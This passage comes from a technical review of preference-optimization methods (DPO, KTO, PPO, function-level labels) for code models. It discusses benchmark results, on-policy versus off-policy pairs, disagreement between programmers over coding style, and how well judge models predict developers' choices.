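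*Focused-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps whole programs but changes how much each part counts. The paper found that errors cluster at a few points. For one problem, the researchers sampled 20 programs from a 7-billion-parameter model and had it continue from the places where the programs diverged. It succeeded 90.02% of the time after a correct choice and 3.17% after a wrong one. The method's loss gives double weight to the part where the two programs in a pair differ and ignores the rejected program's ending.

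*IterPref* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), now known as Target-DPO, takes its pairs from debugging. A model writes a program, reads the test errors and revises the program up to five times. The version that passes becomes the chosen program, and a random earlier version becomes the rejected one. The loss penalises only the rejected program's changed lines but rewards every token of the chosen program. The opening that the two programs share therefore no longer cancels out of the loss, and training makes it more likely, which should also counteract falling probabilities.

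Training on 59,302 pairs with Target-DPO raised CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat's average of nine benchmark scores from 49.3% to 52.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.0%. For a DeepSeek model of similar size, ordinary DPO left the average at 45.5% and Target-DPO raised it to 48.8%.

### DPO against reinforcement learning in 2024

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports the worst result for DPO on code. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is a common reinforcement learning algorithm in which the model learns from rewards for new programs it writes during training. The table shows the percentage of competition problems that Code Llama 34B solved. For each problem, the model could submit 10 of 1,000 programs on CodeContests after screening them on public tests, and it had five attempts on APPS.

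| Training | CodeContests | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.2 | 38.6 | 3.9 |
| DPO | 0.0 | – | – |
| Repeated DPO | 3.2 | 34.2 | 3.7 |
| PPO | 22.4 | 44.4 | 9.1 |

After one pass through the CodeContests pairs, the DPO model often wrote meaningless fragments of code. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that DPO can favour programs that appear in none of the pairs. They prove that any policy PPO can find with a reward model trained on the pairs also minimises the DPO loss, but that the DPO loss has other minimisers that PPO would never choose. PPO applies its penalty to programs the policy is currently writing, so the penalty grows if the policy drifts towards strange code, whereas the DPO loss is computed only on programs in the dataset.

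However, PPO learned from test results in these coding experiments, not from preferences. Each new program was scored on its own, with 10 points if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. DPO used only the order of two programs, and on CodeContests both came from the dataset. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the training signal. Repeated DPO on APPS is a closer comparison, because the model wrote most of the programs itself and they were labelled using the same kind of tests. DPO still did worse there than supervised fine-tuning.

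PPO also needed careful tuning. With a small batch size and without two other adjustments, it lowered the introductory APPS score from 38.6% to 18.0%. For the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, even tuned PPO scored slightly below supervised fine-tuning. DPO's score of exactly zero may likewise reflect a failed training run more than a typical result.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on five preference datasets, then trained reward models on the same pairs and used them for PPO. PPO scored an average of 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding. On the Nectar dataset, DPO lowered the coding score from 45.1 to 39.0, while PPO raised it to 45.6. These datasets contain mostly general conversation, so the result is weaker evidence about pairs of programs. But it shows that PPO can outperform DPO on code without perfect test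 rewards, though by a much smaller margin than with them.

Researchers still train code models with rewards taken directly from tests. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), for example, studies the share of tests passed as a reward, without preference pairs.

### Pairs written by the model itself

DPO did much better when the policy had written both programs in each pair (on-policy pairs) than when the pairs came from another source (off-policy pairs). In *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024) had each model write eight answers to every problem and paired one that passed the tests with one that failed, which gave about 3,000 pairs.

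DPO on these pairs raised CodeQwen1.5 7B from 82.9% to 87.8% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, which means it solved eight more. The other two models tested also improved on all four benchmarks. Fine-tuning CodeQwen1.5 only on its own passing answers lowered its HumanEval score to 79.3%, so it seems to have learned something from the rejected programs that it couldn't learn from the chosen ones.

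The researchers then trained each of two models on the other's pairs. CodeQwen1.5 reached 86.0% with DeepSeek-Coder's programs, a smaller gain than with its own. DeepSeek-Coder got worse on three of the four benchmarks when it trained on CodeQwen1.5's programs. On MBPP, another set of basic Python problems, it scored 74.3% before training, 76.5% after training on its own pairs and 73.5% after training on CodeQwen1.5's.

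These results may help explain why Wu and colleagues saw ordinary DPO lower CodeQwen1.5's HumanEval score from 83.5% to 79.3% on a dataset they had built with GPT-4o. If a model would rarely write either program in a pair, DPO trains it to avoid mistakes it doesn't make. On-policy pairs contain the model's actual mistakes, but they go out of date as the model improves. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) deals with this by having the current policy write two new programs at each step and preferring the one that passes more tests.

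### Supervised fine-tuning and DPO on six qualities

Yin and colleagues compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning on six kinds of preference. They started with APPS problems and human solutions, added solutions from three larger models, and used software tools to form the pairs. No person compared the programs, although the paper's title suggests otherwise.

For correctness, the researchers ranked programs by their test results. For security, they inserted vulnerabilities into sound code. A code checker found "code smells", patterns such as poor structure that often lead to trouble later. The programs in the remaining pairs differed in how many processor instructions they used, how many possible paths ran through the code, or how long they were.

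The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, in percent. Correctness is the share of problems solved in five attempts, and security comes from a separate benchmark. The other rows cover only programs that passed their tests, and give the share that had no code smells, or were faster, simpler or shorter than a reference solution.

| Quality | Before training | Fine-tuning | DPO | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
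|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 20.8 | 27.0 | 25.4 | 25.8 |
| Security | 70.2 | 86.8 | 71.9 | 86.4 |
| No code smells | 82.1 | 94.8 | 84.9 | 94.7 |
| Speed | 80.8 | 84.5 | 78.0 | 85.9 |
| Simplicity | 30.0 | 96.2 | 63.2 | 97.6 |
| Conciseness | 43.3 | 94.9 | 49.7 | 97.7 |

Fine-tuning alone was best on the first three qualities, and adding DPO helped on the last three. Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the chosen program can be improved. A program that passes every test can't become more correct, so the model should imitate it, and DPO risks making that program less likely. But the fastest program in a dataset may not be the fastest possible, so moving probability away from it can lead the model to a faster one.

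The probability goes to whatever the model already favours, though. After fine-tuning on fast programs, that may well be fast code, but nothing in the DPO loss steers the probability towards faster code. The benefit is also smaller than the table suggests, because the last three rows leave out programs that fail their tests. The fine-tuned model wrote a program that was both correct and simpler than the reference for 22.8% of problems, and adding DPO lowered this to 20.4%. For DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, adding DPO also lowered the share of correct programs that were fast, from 84.7% to 81.0%.

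Yin and colleagues' findings seem to contradict those of Miao and colleagues, who got better results from DPO than from fine-tuning. The source of the programs probably explains much of the difference. Yin and colleagues' chosen programs came from people and larger models, so their model could learn new solutions from fine-tuning, but the pairs used for DPO were off-policy. Miao and colleagues' models had written all the chosen programs themselves, so they had less to gain from fine-tuning on them.

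Yin and colleagues also combined the fine-tuning and DPO losses. Their method starts close to fine-tuning and gives DPO more weight as the chosen programs become more likely. It usually beat fine-tuning followed by DPO on speed, simplicity and conciseness. It matched fine-tuning on correctness for two of the six models and did worse for the other four.

### Labels for individual functions

*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) labels each function in a program as well as the whole program. It builds on KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), which trains on single programs labelled good or bad instead of pairs. KTO pushes each good program's log-probability, relative to the reference model, above a baseline that tracks how far the policy has moved overall, and pushes each bad program's below it.

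The new method works in four steps:

1. A 32-billion-parameter model rewrites a known solution as several functions, and the researchers keep the rewrite only if it still passes the original tests.
2. The same large model writes tests for each function, and the researchers keep those that the known solution passes.
3. The researchers empty the functions, leaving only their names, inputs and descriptions, and the model in training fills them in eight times.
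4. They insert each new function into the known solution and test it there, so errors in other functions can't affect its label. They also run the original tests on the complete new program.

The loss applies KTO once to the whole program and once to the tokens of each function. If a program fails because of one function, training can still reinforce the others.

The researchers compared the method with DPO, KTO and Target-DPO. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the two hardest benchmarks. BigCodeBench Hard contains tasks that require calls to several software libraries.

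| Training | Qwen 3B, BigCodeBench Hard | Qwen 3B, LiveCodeBench | DeepSeek 6.7B, BigCodeBench Hard | DeepSeek 6.7B, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 10.0 | 10.8 | 12.7 |
| DPO | 11.5 | 11.2 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Target-DPO | 10.8 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 11.2 |
| KTO | 11.5 | 11.6 | 12.2 | 12.7 |
| Function-level labels | 12.8 | 12.7 | 12.8 | 13.1 |

With function-level training, the Qwen model solved only two more of the 148 tasks in BigCodeBench Hard than it did with KTO, which the paper reports as an 11.3% gain. The gain seems real, because function-level training beat KTO on both hard benchmarks in all three repetitions with different random seeds. On the five easier benchmarks, the averages differed by at most 0.2 points.

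The comparison with Target-DPO is less fair, because Target-DPO used its own published pairs while the other methods trained mainly on programs the model had written. DPO, which also used the model's programs, slightly improved the Qwen model on both hard benchmarks. This fits the earlier evidence that DPO works better with on-policy pairs.

A repair test supports the function labels more strongly than the benchmark scores do. Nechnech and colleagues took failing programs that contained both good and bad functions. Replacing the bad functions with correct versions repaired 74.9% of the programs. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions labelled good repaired 1.2%.

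Labels from a judge model didn't work as a substitute. GPT-5.4 mini read each function and its tests and predicted whether the function would pass. It correctly classified 94.1% of the failing functions but only 52.2% of the passing ones. Training on its labels lowered the Qwen model's BigCodeBench Hard score to about 9.5%, below its starting score.

The method suits only programs that divide naturally into functions, so the researchers left out the hardest competition problems. The largest model they tested had 7 billion parameters.

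### Which failures come from the algorithm, the pairs and the format

The DPO loss allows the chosen program to become less likely because it only rewards the margin between the chosen and rejected programs. Supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen programs doesn't have this effect. The choice of pairs affects how much damage this displacement does. Razin and colleagues prove that displacement depends on how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers are. When they removed the most similar pairs from the refusal data, the model no longer lost its refusals. This worked better than adding a fine-tuning term to the loss. Removing similar pairs is a trade-off for developers of code models, because nearly identical programs also show most clearly what the error was.

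The harm from off-policy programs is mainly a data problem. Nechnech and colleagues also found it with KTO, which uses neither pairs nor the DPO loss. When they trained the DeepSeek model on programs written by the Qwen model, its LiveCodeBench score after KTO was 11.2% instead of 12.7%. With function-level labels, the score fell only from 13.1% to 12.7%, perhaps because each label covers less code.

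A single preference label cannot show where an error is, no matter how the pairs or the loss are changed. The methods that find the error all use more information, which they get by comparing the text of the two programs or running more tests. KTO's good-or-bad label and PPO's reward of 0 or 10 have the same limit because they also cover a whole program. But programs that all pass or all fail also yield no preference pair, while KTO can still use them.

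A whole-program label can also reinforce a bug. In the Qwen model's training data, 1,397 programs passed the original tests even though at least one of their functions failed its own tests. One was a task scheduler with a function that returned too low an answer for some inputs, which the original tests didn't cover. In a preference pair, this program would be "chosen", and DPO would push the model toward the faulty function along with the rest of the code. When Nechnech and colleagues ignored the function labels in such conflicting cases, the score on BigCodeBench Hard fell to 11.5%, the same as KTO without any function labels.

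## Coding style and disagreement between programmers

When a rater overlooks a bug, the label is wrong, and a test or a more careful rater could correct it. But two competent programmers can prefer different coding styles without either being mistaken. Ordinary preference training still gives each program a single score for all programmers, even though their tastes differ.

### Rules that a tool can check

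Some aspects of style can be checked without preference data. A linter scans source code for departures from a written convention, such as the naming and layout rules of PEP 8, Python's standard style guide. In the order-value example, a linter can flag program B for putting "if n == 0: return 0" on one line and for having no documentation. Programmers may disagree about the convention, but once a team has chosen one, the linter produces the same result no matter who runs it.

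Program A's only comment, "Return the mean value of a customer's orders", mostly repeats the function's name. Developers will disagree about whether it is helpful or clutter. Weyssow, Kamanda and Sahraoui (2024), in *CodeUltraFeedback*, point out that tools such as linters enforce rules without understanding language, so they can't assess whether a comment adds meaning. Similarly, a linter can count functions but can't determine how many shorter ones a long function should be split into.

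### How much programmers disagree

Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*, reanalysed two collections of Java snippets that people had rated for readability from 1 to 5. Some raters gave a 5 and others a 1 to the same snippet, which was short but had no indentation and used vague names. The researchers then grouped the ratings as unreadable, neutral or readable, and tested how well one label per snippet could match each person's rating. Even an ideal model that always gave each snippet's most common label reached only 64% accuracy on one collection and 47% on the other.

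Some of this disagreement is noise. Vitale and colleagues checked 384 pairs of ratings from each collection, where the same person had given both ratings in a pair. They found no rational explanation for the two ratings in 32% of the pairs from one collection and 23% from the other.

Shared experience also seems to affect agreement. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) reports an agreement score of 0.14 among Java developers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Among advanced developers it was only slightly higher, at 0.16. But *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024) found mostly moderate to good agreement among developers who had all contributed regularly to a specific codebase, and cautions that such agreement may exist only within one company or like-minded group. A reward model trained on labels from a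 single company could therefore learn only the house style, even if the labels are very consistent.

### Four kinds of taste, rated by 73 experts

In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) collected preferences between programs that, by design, both work. They chose four axes and surveyed 25 software engineers, who on average agreed that the axes mattered and that the right choice depends partly on the project. They then assembled 2,944 pairs of Python programs, with the two programs in each pair solving the same problem.

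| Axis | What differs within a pair | Pairs | Average gap between two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commenting | Share of lines that are comments | 765 | 1.93 |
| Modularity | Number of functions and modules per line | 706 | 1.81 |
| Complexity | How time and memory use grow with the input | 1,030 | 1.67 |
| Readability | A combined score from features such as line length and number of loops | 442 | 1.49 |

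For the commenting and modularity pairs, the researchers took existing programs with few comments or no separate functions, had a small model write versions with more comments or with separate functions, and reviewed the results by hand. In the other pairs, people wrote both programs.

The 73 experts had computer science degrees and a background in software engineering. Each pair of programs was rated by three experts on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer the first program) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), with no neutral option. The instructions identified which program had more comments, more functions and so on, so the experts' disagreements didn't come from overlooking these differences.

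On commenting, two experts rating the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average. Two raters choosing at random from the six ratings would differ by 1.94, so the experts agreed about as little as random raters. They may still have had real preferences, since two camps with firm and opposite views would produce gaps at least as large. For a function that generates Fibonacci numbers, one expert strongly preferred the heavily commented version and the other two preferred the version with few comments. Each expert rated about 90 or 180 pairs, so the dataset could show whether individual experts consistently prefer comments, but the published analysis only compares experts with one another.

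### Models that choose one style in words and another in code

Mokhova and colleagues also tested 13 language models. Each model chose between two descriptions of a solution, such as "use minimal commenting" and "use extensive commenting". In a separate session, it chose between the two programs themselves. The researchers counted how often the two choices matched, and how often a model kept its choice when they swapped the order of the options. The table shows the results for five of the models.

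| Model | Same style in words and code | Same choice after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 25% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% | 55% |
| Llama-3-70B | 68% | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90% | 0% |

GPT-5 mini chose the opposite style in code three times out of four. Qwen3-8B looks consistent only because it kept picking the option in the same position. Asking both questions in one conversation didn't make the three commercial models more consistent, and their answers matched in 15% to 33% of cases.

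These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. We also don't know how consistent people are, because the experts never chose between descriptions alone. Their entry test checked whether they could recognise the program with more comments, not whether they would prefer the same style both times. Still, a developer who wants to know a judge model's style preferences should look at the labels it produces instead of asking it.

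Five of the models then rated every pair on the experts' scale. Most used the extreme ratings far more than the experts did, so graded labels from these models would record many close calls as strong preferences. The exception was GPT-5 mini, whose ratings had nearly the same overall spread as the experts' ratings. On individual pairs, however, its ratings were 1.85 points from the experts' average, compared with 1.25 for Qwen3-Coder-30B, so a judge can match the experts' overall spread and still give strong and weak ratings to the wrong pairs.

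The researchers read 20 complexity pairs on which GPT-5 mini and at least one expert disagreed, and found that the model relied on assumptions that weren't in the task and on qualities other than complexity. But some of its reasons were sound. In one pair, the task was to pack the most valuable items within a weight limit and return both the items and their value. GPT-5 mini strongly preferred a slow program that tried every combination, partly because the faster program returned only the value. The researchers had included the pair as a matter of taste about complexity, but the faster program didn't complete the task.

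### When 60% want comments and 40% don't

Suppose that 60% of programmers always choose the commented version of a function and 40% always choose the version without comments. If a random programmer labels each pair, the Bradley-Terry model scores the commented version log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points higher. Every programmer in this example has a firm preference, but the gap looks like a mild preference for comments. A policy that maximises this score adds comments to every function, so 40% of programmers always get the version they would have rejected.

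The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model makes the policy less extreme but no better at matching individual programmers' preferences. If the starting model comments half of its functions, the best policy under the penalty comments 98% of them when β is 0.1 and 60% when β is 1. Although 60% matches the share of programmers who prefer comments, a policy that comments 60% of functions at random gives programmers the version they want only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Always commenting gives them that version 60% of the time, and a policy given each programmer's preference can reach 100%.

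The 60% score also does not show whether programmers differ in their preferences. Labellers would produce the same score if each were undecided and chose comments six times out of ten, in which case knowing who the user is would not help predict their choice.

The score also doesn't show how much each side cares. Suppose comments are worth 1 point to each programmer who wants them and −3 points to each of the others, who may work on small screens. The average value of commenting is then 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so a model that serves everyone should leave comments out, yet the labels are the same as before. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that no method can reliably learn which option has the highest average value from comparisons that don't identify the rater.

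Compromises cause a further problem. Shirali and colleagues give an example about the length of summaries, which works equally well for comments. Three equally large groups value three levels of commenting as follows:

| Group | Heavy | Moderate | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants many comments | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Wants no comments | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Slightly prefers a few | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

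If each group chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, moderate commenting wins 50.3% of its comparisons against each extreme. DPO therefore ranks it first, although it has the lowest average value and only the group with the weakest preferences likes it best.

The choice of programs to compare can change a reward model, as described earlier, and it also matters when programmers disagree. In another example from the same paper, two groups of equal size favour different options, and raising a third option's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two.

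Recording who gave each label recovers some of the missing information. Two labels from the same person help show whether people who want comments in one function also want them in the next. Shirali and colleagues use these pairs of labels to estimate how much people differ and to correct the DPO loss approximately. If every group labels every pair of code samples, they can find the best single policy exactly, but only by discarding all the pairs on which the groups disagree. They prove that no loss of this kind can use the discarded pairs. Using all the data requires separate reward models for different users, which take more compute to train and more space to store.

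Shirali and colleagues want one policy that serves everybody as well as possible. They note that a shared policy may be better than a personalised one where truth or safety is at stake. In code, that reasoning would apply to correctness and security, but it doesn't seem to apply to comments.

### CodeUltraFeedback and the taste of a judge

CodeUltraFeedback was an early attempt to train a code model on style and similar preferences. Weyssow and colleagues took 10,000 programming requests and assigned each one to one of five preferences: following instructions, explaining the code, efficiency, readability or coding style. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 14, answered each request. GPT-3.5 read the four answers together, rated each from 1 to 5 on the assigned preference, and gave a written reason for each rating. DPO training used the highest-rated answer as the chosen one and the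 lowest-rated as the rejected one.

The labels did not come directly from programmers' preferences. The instructions for rating readability are mostly about comments and documentation, and the top mark requires both to be "comprehensive". GPT-3.5 gave one search program a 2, with the explanation that the code was clear but the comments were minimal. Using these instructions amounts to letting the 60% in the 60/40 example label every pair.

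The researchers trained CodeLlama-7B-Instruct on these pairs, with or without earlier supervised fine-tuning on about 100,000 GPT-4 answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then rated the models' answers to 500 requests kept out of training, on a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows the average ratings when both judges used GPT-4's answers as a reference, and the percentage of problems solved in one attempt on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests.

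| Training | GPT-3.5's rating | GPT-4's rating | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.46 | 4.72 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 5.83 | 5.84 | 45.6 |
| DPO | 6.79 | 5.08 | 35.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 7.08 | 5.85 | 36.7 |

Adding DPO after fine-tuning raised the model's rating by 1.25 points when GPT-3.5 was the judge and by 0.01 when GPT-4 was. GPT-3.5 had supplied the DPO labels and GPT-4 had written the fine-tuning answers, so each judge's ratings rose more with the training data it had helped to make. The gain under GPT-3.5 shows that the model learned what GPT-3.5 rates highly and could apply it to new requests, but it doesn't show that programmers would like the code better.

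Some evidence favours GPT-3.5. Two of the researchers rated 100 answers, and GPT-3.5's readability ratings were closer to theirs than GPT-4's were, and closer than the two researchers' ratings were to each other. But they counted ratings up to two points apart as agreement, and all the answers came from the fully trained model, so the check can't show whether people noticed an improvement. A stronger test would have outside programmers compare code from before and after DPO without knowing which is which. It would also report results separately for programmers who like many comments and those who like few, since an average can rise while one group gets worse code.

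DPO also undid most of the gain in correctness from fine-tuning, lowering the HumanEval+ score from 45.6% to 36.7%. The choice of judge may be part of the reason. When the researchers had both judges rate solutions to these problems, GPT-4 gave clearly higher ratings to solutions that passed the tests, while GPT-3.5 rated passing and failing solutions similarly. The journal version, by Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2026), reports a 10.5% relative improvement on HumanEval+. That figure compares the final model with the model before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show the drop from DPO.

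### Fitting the individual programmer

A personalised model needs data on each user's preferences, but few people will label hundreds of pairs. Vitale and colleagues gave GPT-4o three of a developer's own readability ratings and asked it to predict the rest. It did worse than an older, much smaller model that didn't distinguish between developers. The older model had learned from other developers' ratings, which GPT-4o hadn't seen, and three examples may be too few. Inconsistent ratings from the same person make the task harder, because the inconsistencies largely average out across many raters but not within one person's few examples.

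*Style2Code* (2025) describes the same shortage of data in MPCoder, an earlier system that learns the styles of many users and needs a large sample of code from each. Style2Code instead aims to control style without retraining for each user. *TOM-SWE* (2025) derives 15 profiles of developers' habits, such as testing and documentation, from 453 real sessions with coding agents. It also introduces a benchmark in which an agent must infer a simulated user's preferences from earlier sessions.

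Developers can also train a model for groups of programmers instead of individuals. In *Beyond Correct Patches*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote separate criteria for explaining repaired code to novices, who get step-by-step guidance, and to experienced developers, who get brief notes on trade-offs. GPT-4 scored candidate explanations on these criteria, and an explanation could be "chosen" only if the repaired code also passed its tests. In a study with 200 developers, beginners preferred the resulting model's feedback in 71.5% of comparisons. These human choices are better evidence than a model judge's ratings. However, the researchers also changed the DPO method, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from tailoring the feedback.

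Even when users say exactly what they want, models often fail to deliver it. *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 100 software tasks, each with a simulated user who makes specific demands. For example, a student wants an explanation, and a shop owner can't install software. An agent succeeds only if it completes the task and meets every demand. GPT-6 Astra did best, succeeding on 48% of the tasks.

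GPT-6 Luna completed 45% of the tasks when the users made no personal demands and 24% when they did. It completed the task and met every demand in 19% of cases. Telling it all the demands at the start raised this to 20%. The drop from 45% to 24% is probably larger than it would be on ordinary tasks, because Wang and colleagues looked for tasks that Luna could solve without the demands but not with them. The demands are also explicit, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can guess unstated preferences.

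Adapting a model to a project may sometimes work better than adapting it to an individual developer. *Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters* (2025) cites an experiment on the source code of Microsoft Office in which models trained on a single project always did better than those trained on a single developer's code. The experiment used simple models that predict the next piece of code from the few before it, so the result may not hold for more complex ones.

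## Requirements that depend on the project, the file and the user

Programmers with different tastes can disagree about a program even when they have the same information. They can also disagree because the program has to fit different projects. The online shop in the order-value example stores every amount of money as a whole number of cents. Suppose a code model writes two versions of the function that both handle an empty order list and differ only in the last line:

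```python
return round(t / n)    # whole cents
return t / n           # exact average
```

For three orders of 1000, 1050 and 1050 cents, the rounding version returns 1033 and the exact version returns 1033.33. A developer at the shop should label the rounding version as better, while a developer at a research company that combines thousands of these averages should label the exact version as better, because rounding errors could add up.

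### How training averages two correct labels

A reward model usually sees only the request and one program. If both developers typed the same request, the input doesn't distinguish the shop from the research company, so the same pair gets opposite labels. Suppose 70% of the labels come from projects with a whole-cents rule. As in the earlier example about comments, a policy that maximises the learned score follows the majority, so it rounds everywhere and writes the wrong program for the remaining projects. No reward model with this input can match more than 70% of the labels, and more labels from the same mix of projects won't raise that limit.

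The cents rule is an example of the hidden context that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe. Unlike a preference for comments, it applies to everyone on the project, so developers can add it to the reward model's input without knowing anything about the user. The model can then score the same program high in one project and low in another.

Adding the rule to the input works only if the labellers knew it too.

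| Labeller applies the rule | Reward model sees the rule | What training teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Round where the rule applies |
| Yes | No | Do whatever most projects want |
| No | Yes | Ignore the rule |
| No | No | Do whatever labellers assume |

If a contractor labels pairs without reading the project's rules, the labels are the same whether or not a rule is present. The reward model then learns that the text of the rule doesn't affect which program is better.

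### Votes cast inside an editor

One way to find labellers who know the project is to ask programmers while they are working on it. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a free extension for Visual Studio Code that sends the programmer's current file to two of ten models and shows their completions one above the other. Pressing Tab accepts the top one, pressing Shift+Tab accepts the bottom one, and a programmer who wants neither keeps typing. Each acceptance counts as a vote for the model that wrote the completion. In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes.

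The longer users waited, the less likely they were to accept either completion, which reduced the number of votes. The extension waits until both completions are ready before showing them, so the faster model gains no advantage from its speed. It also shows fast pairs of models more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds.

The order of the completions had a large effect, with users accepting the top one 86% of the time. Chi and colleagues randomise the order, so no model benefits from it on average, but the bias still weakens the signal. If the top position adds a fixed amount to a completion's score in the Bradley-Terry model, that amount is log(0.86/0.14) = 1.82. A completion that users would otherwise prefer 73% of the time wins 94% of its votes from the top and 31% from the bottom, or about 63% overall. Thousands of votes are still enough to rank the models, but a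 single vote is weak evidence about which completion was better.

Users took a median of 6 seconds to accept the top completion and 9 seconds to accept the bottom one. Chi and colleagues conclude that users weren't pressing Tab automatically. But the developers in CodePrefBench missed errors even though they spent an average of 7.8 minutes on each task. Users who accept a completion within seconds haven't yet run it or had to maintain it. Their vote stays the same if they delete the code a minute later, if it fails a test, or if a colleague has to rewrite it. A developer at the shop could accept the exact version of the order-value function and notice the fractions only when an invoice doesn't add up. Chi and colleagues suggest measuring how long accepted code survives, but leave this to future work.

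The votes also leave out most of what users did with the suggestions. The extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions, or about 390 for each vote. Some users who kept typing had presumably decided that neither completion was good enough, which a "reject both" option would record, but others may never have looked at the completions.

Even when a vote reflects a project's rules, a model trained on that vote may not have access to them. The user knows the whole project, but the extension sends only the current file, up to 8,000 tokens, and users can bar the researchers from storing it. To protect sensitive code, Chi and colleagues initially released only a small set of hand-checked examples. A reward model trained on votes without the files would have labels that depend on a rule missing from its input, as in the table's second row.

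The rankings suggest that users judge something that standard coding benchmarks don't measure. They correlated at 0.62 with votes on coding questions in Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, but only between −0.15 and 0.10 with three standard benchmarks. Users' choices also depended on the task. Of 90 win rates, 28 changed substantially between application development and algorithm design, compared with 6 between Python and other languages. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since algorithm design made up only 18% of the data and win rates in small groups are noisy.

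### Can judge models predict these choices?

In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on choices users made during their own work. Their framework, TRACE, covers about 500 pairs in each of three settings. The completion pairs come from Copilot Arena and the chat pairs from Chatbot Arena.

The editing pairs come from users who highlighted some code, typed an instruction and chose between two edited versions. The researchers who collected these data also used them to build *EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 540 real editing problems, some of which depend on the surrounding file, the highlighted code or the position of the cursor. Of the 40 models tested, only one solved more than 60% of the problems, and success rates varied by up to 11% with the amount of context supplied.

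In TRACE, seven of the judges were general-purpose models, four were models trained to judge, and two were reward models. Each judge saw both answers, along with the prompt or surrounding code. TRACE presented every pair in both orders and based its main figures on pairs where the judge chose the same answer both times. The table shows the most accurate judge in each setting. The last column shows how often a majority of human annotators agreed with the original user on a sample of 30 pairs.

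| Setting | Best judge | Pairs with a consistent verdict | Accuracy on those pairs | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 68.1% | 83.3% |
| Editing | Skywork Critic | 57% | 56.1% | 66.7% |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1 | 36% | 67.4% | 70.0% |

The best judges were thus 6 to 18 percentage points above chance. Even these margins overstate how well some of them did, because they leave out the pairs on which the judges contradicted themselves. If each of those pairs counts as half a point, Atla Selene 1's accuracy on chat falls to about 56%, and GPT-5 mini becomes the best judge there at about 64%. Skywork Critic's result on editing is barely distinguishable from guessing, because it is based on about 285 pairs and is the best of 13 attempts.

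People seem to do better, but 30 pairs are too few to show by how much. Agreement on 20 of 30 editing pairs is compatible with a true rate from about 49% to 81%. Based on the human figures, other programmers also often seem unable to infer the user's choice from the material in the dataset. Some of the disagreement between judges and users may therefore come from missing information or careless votes, which a better judge couldn't correct.

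### Which qualities the judges weigh differently

To find out why judges and users disagreed, Mittal and colleagues extracted a list of qualities, or rubric items, from the answers themselves:

1. GPT-4o described how the two answers in a sample of pairs differed, and three engineers explained their own choices on 30 pairs per setting. A language model merged these descriptions into a list of rubric items.
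2. GPT-5.1 compared the answers in every pair on each item and marked which one was better, or neither.
3. The researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted the users' choices from these marks, and a separate one for each judge. Each item's coefficient shows how strongly it goes with being chosen.

Eight items across the three settings were misaligned, meaning that the judges' pooled coefficient differed significantly from the users' coefficient. Judges gave too little weight to explicitness and clarity in both completion and editing. In completion, they also gave too much weight to whether the code's logic matched the request. In chat, they overvalued explanations of the code and undervalued detail specific to the user's problem.

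Both completions in one pair implement stockSpan, which takes a list of daily share prices and counts, for each day, how long the price had been no higher than it was that day. One completion handles every day in a single loop. The other sets the first day's answer explicitly and starts the loop on the second day. The user accepted the explicit version, but five of the eight judges with a consistent verdict chose the single loop. GPT-5.1 had marked the explicit version as clearer and the single loop as closer to the required behaviour.

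Nobody recorded why the user preferred the explicit version. Clarity is a plausible reason, but the user may also have been matching code elsewhere in the file. The judges' choice may have been sound too. The code resembles Java, where setting the first answer would crash if the list of prices were empty, because the list of answers would then be empty too. As with the order-value function, whether the crash matters depends on the rest of the program.

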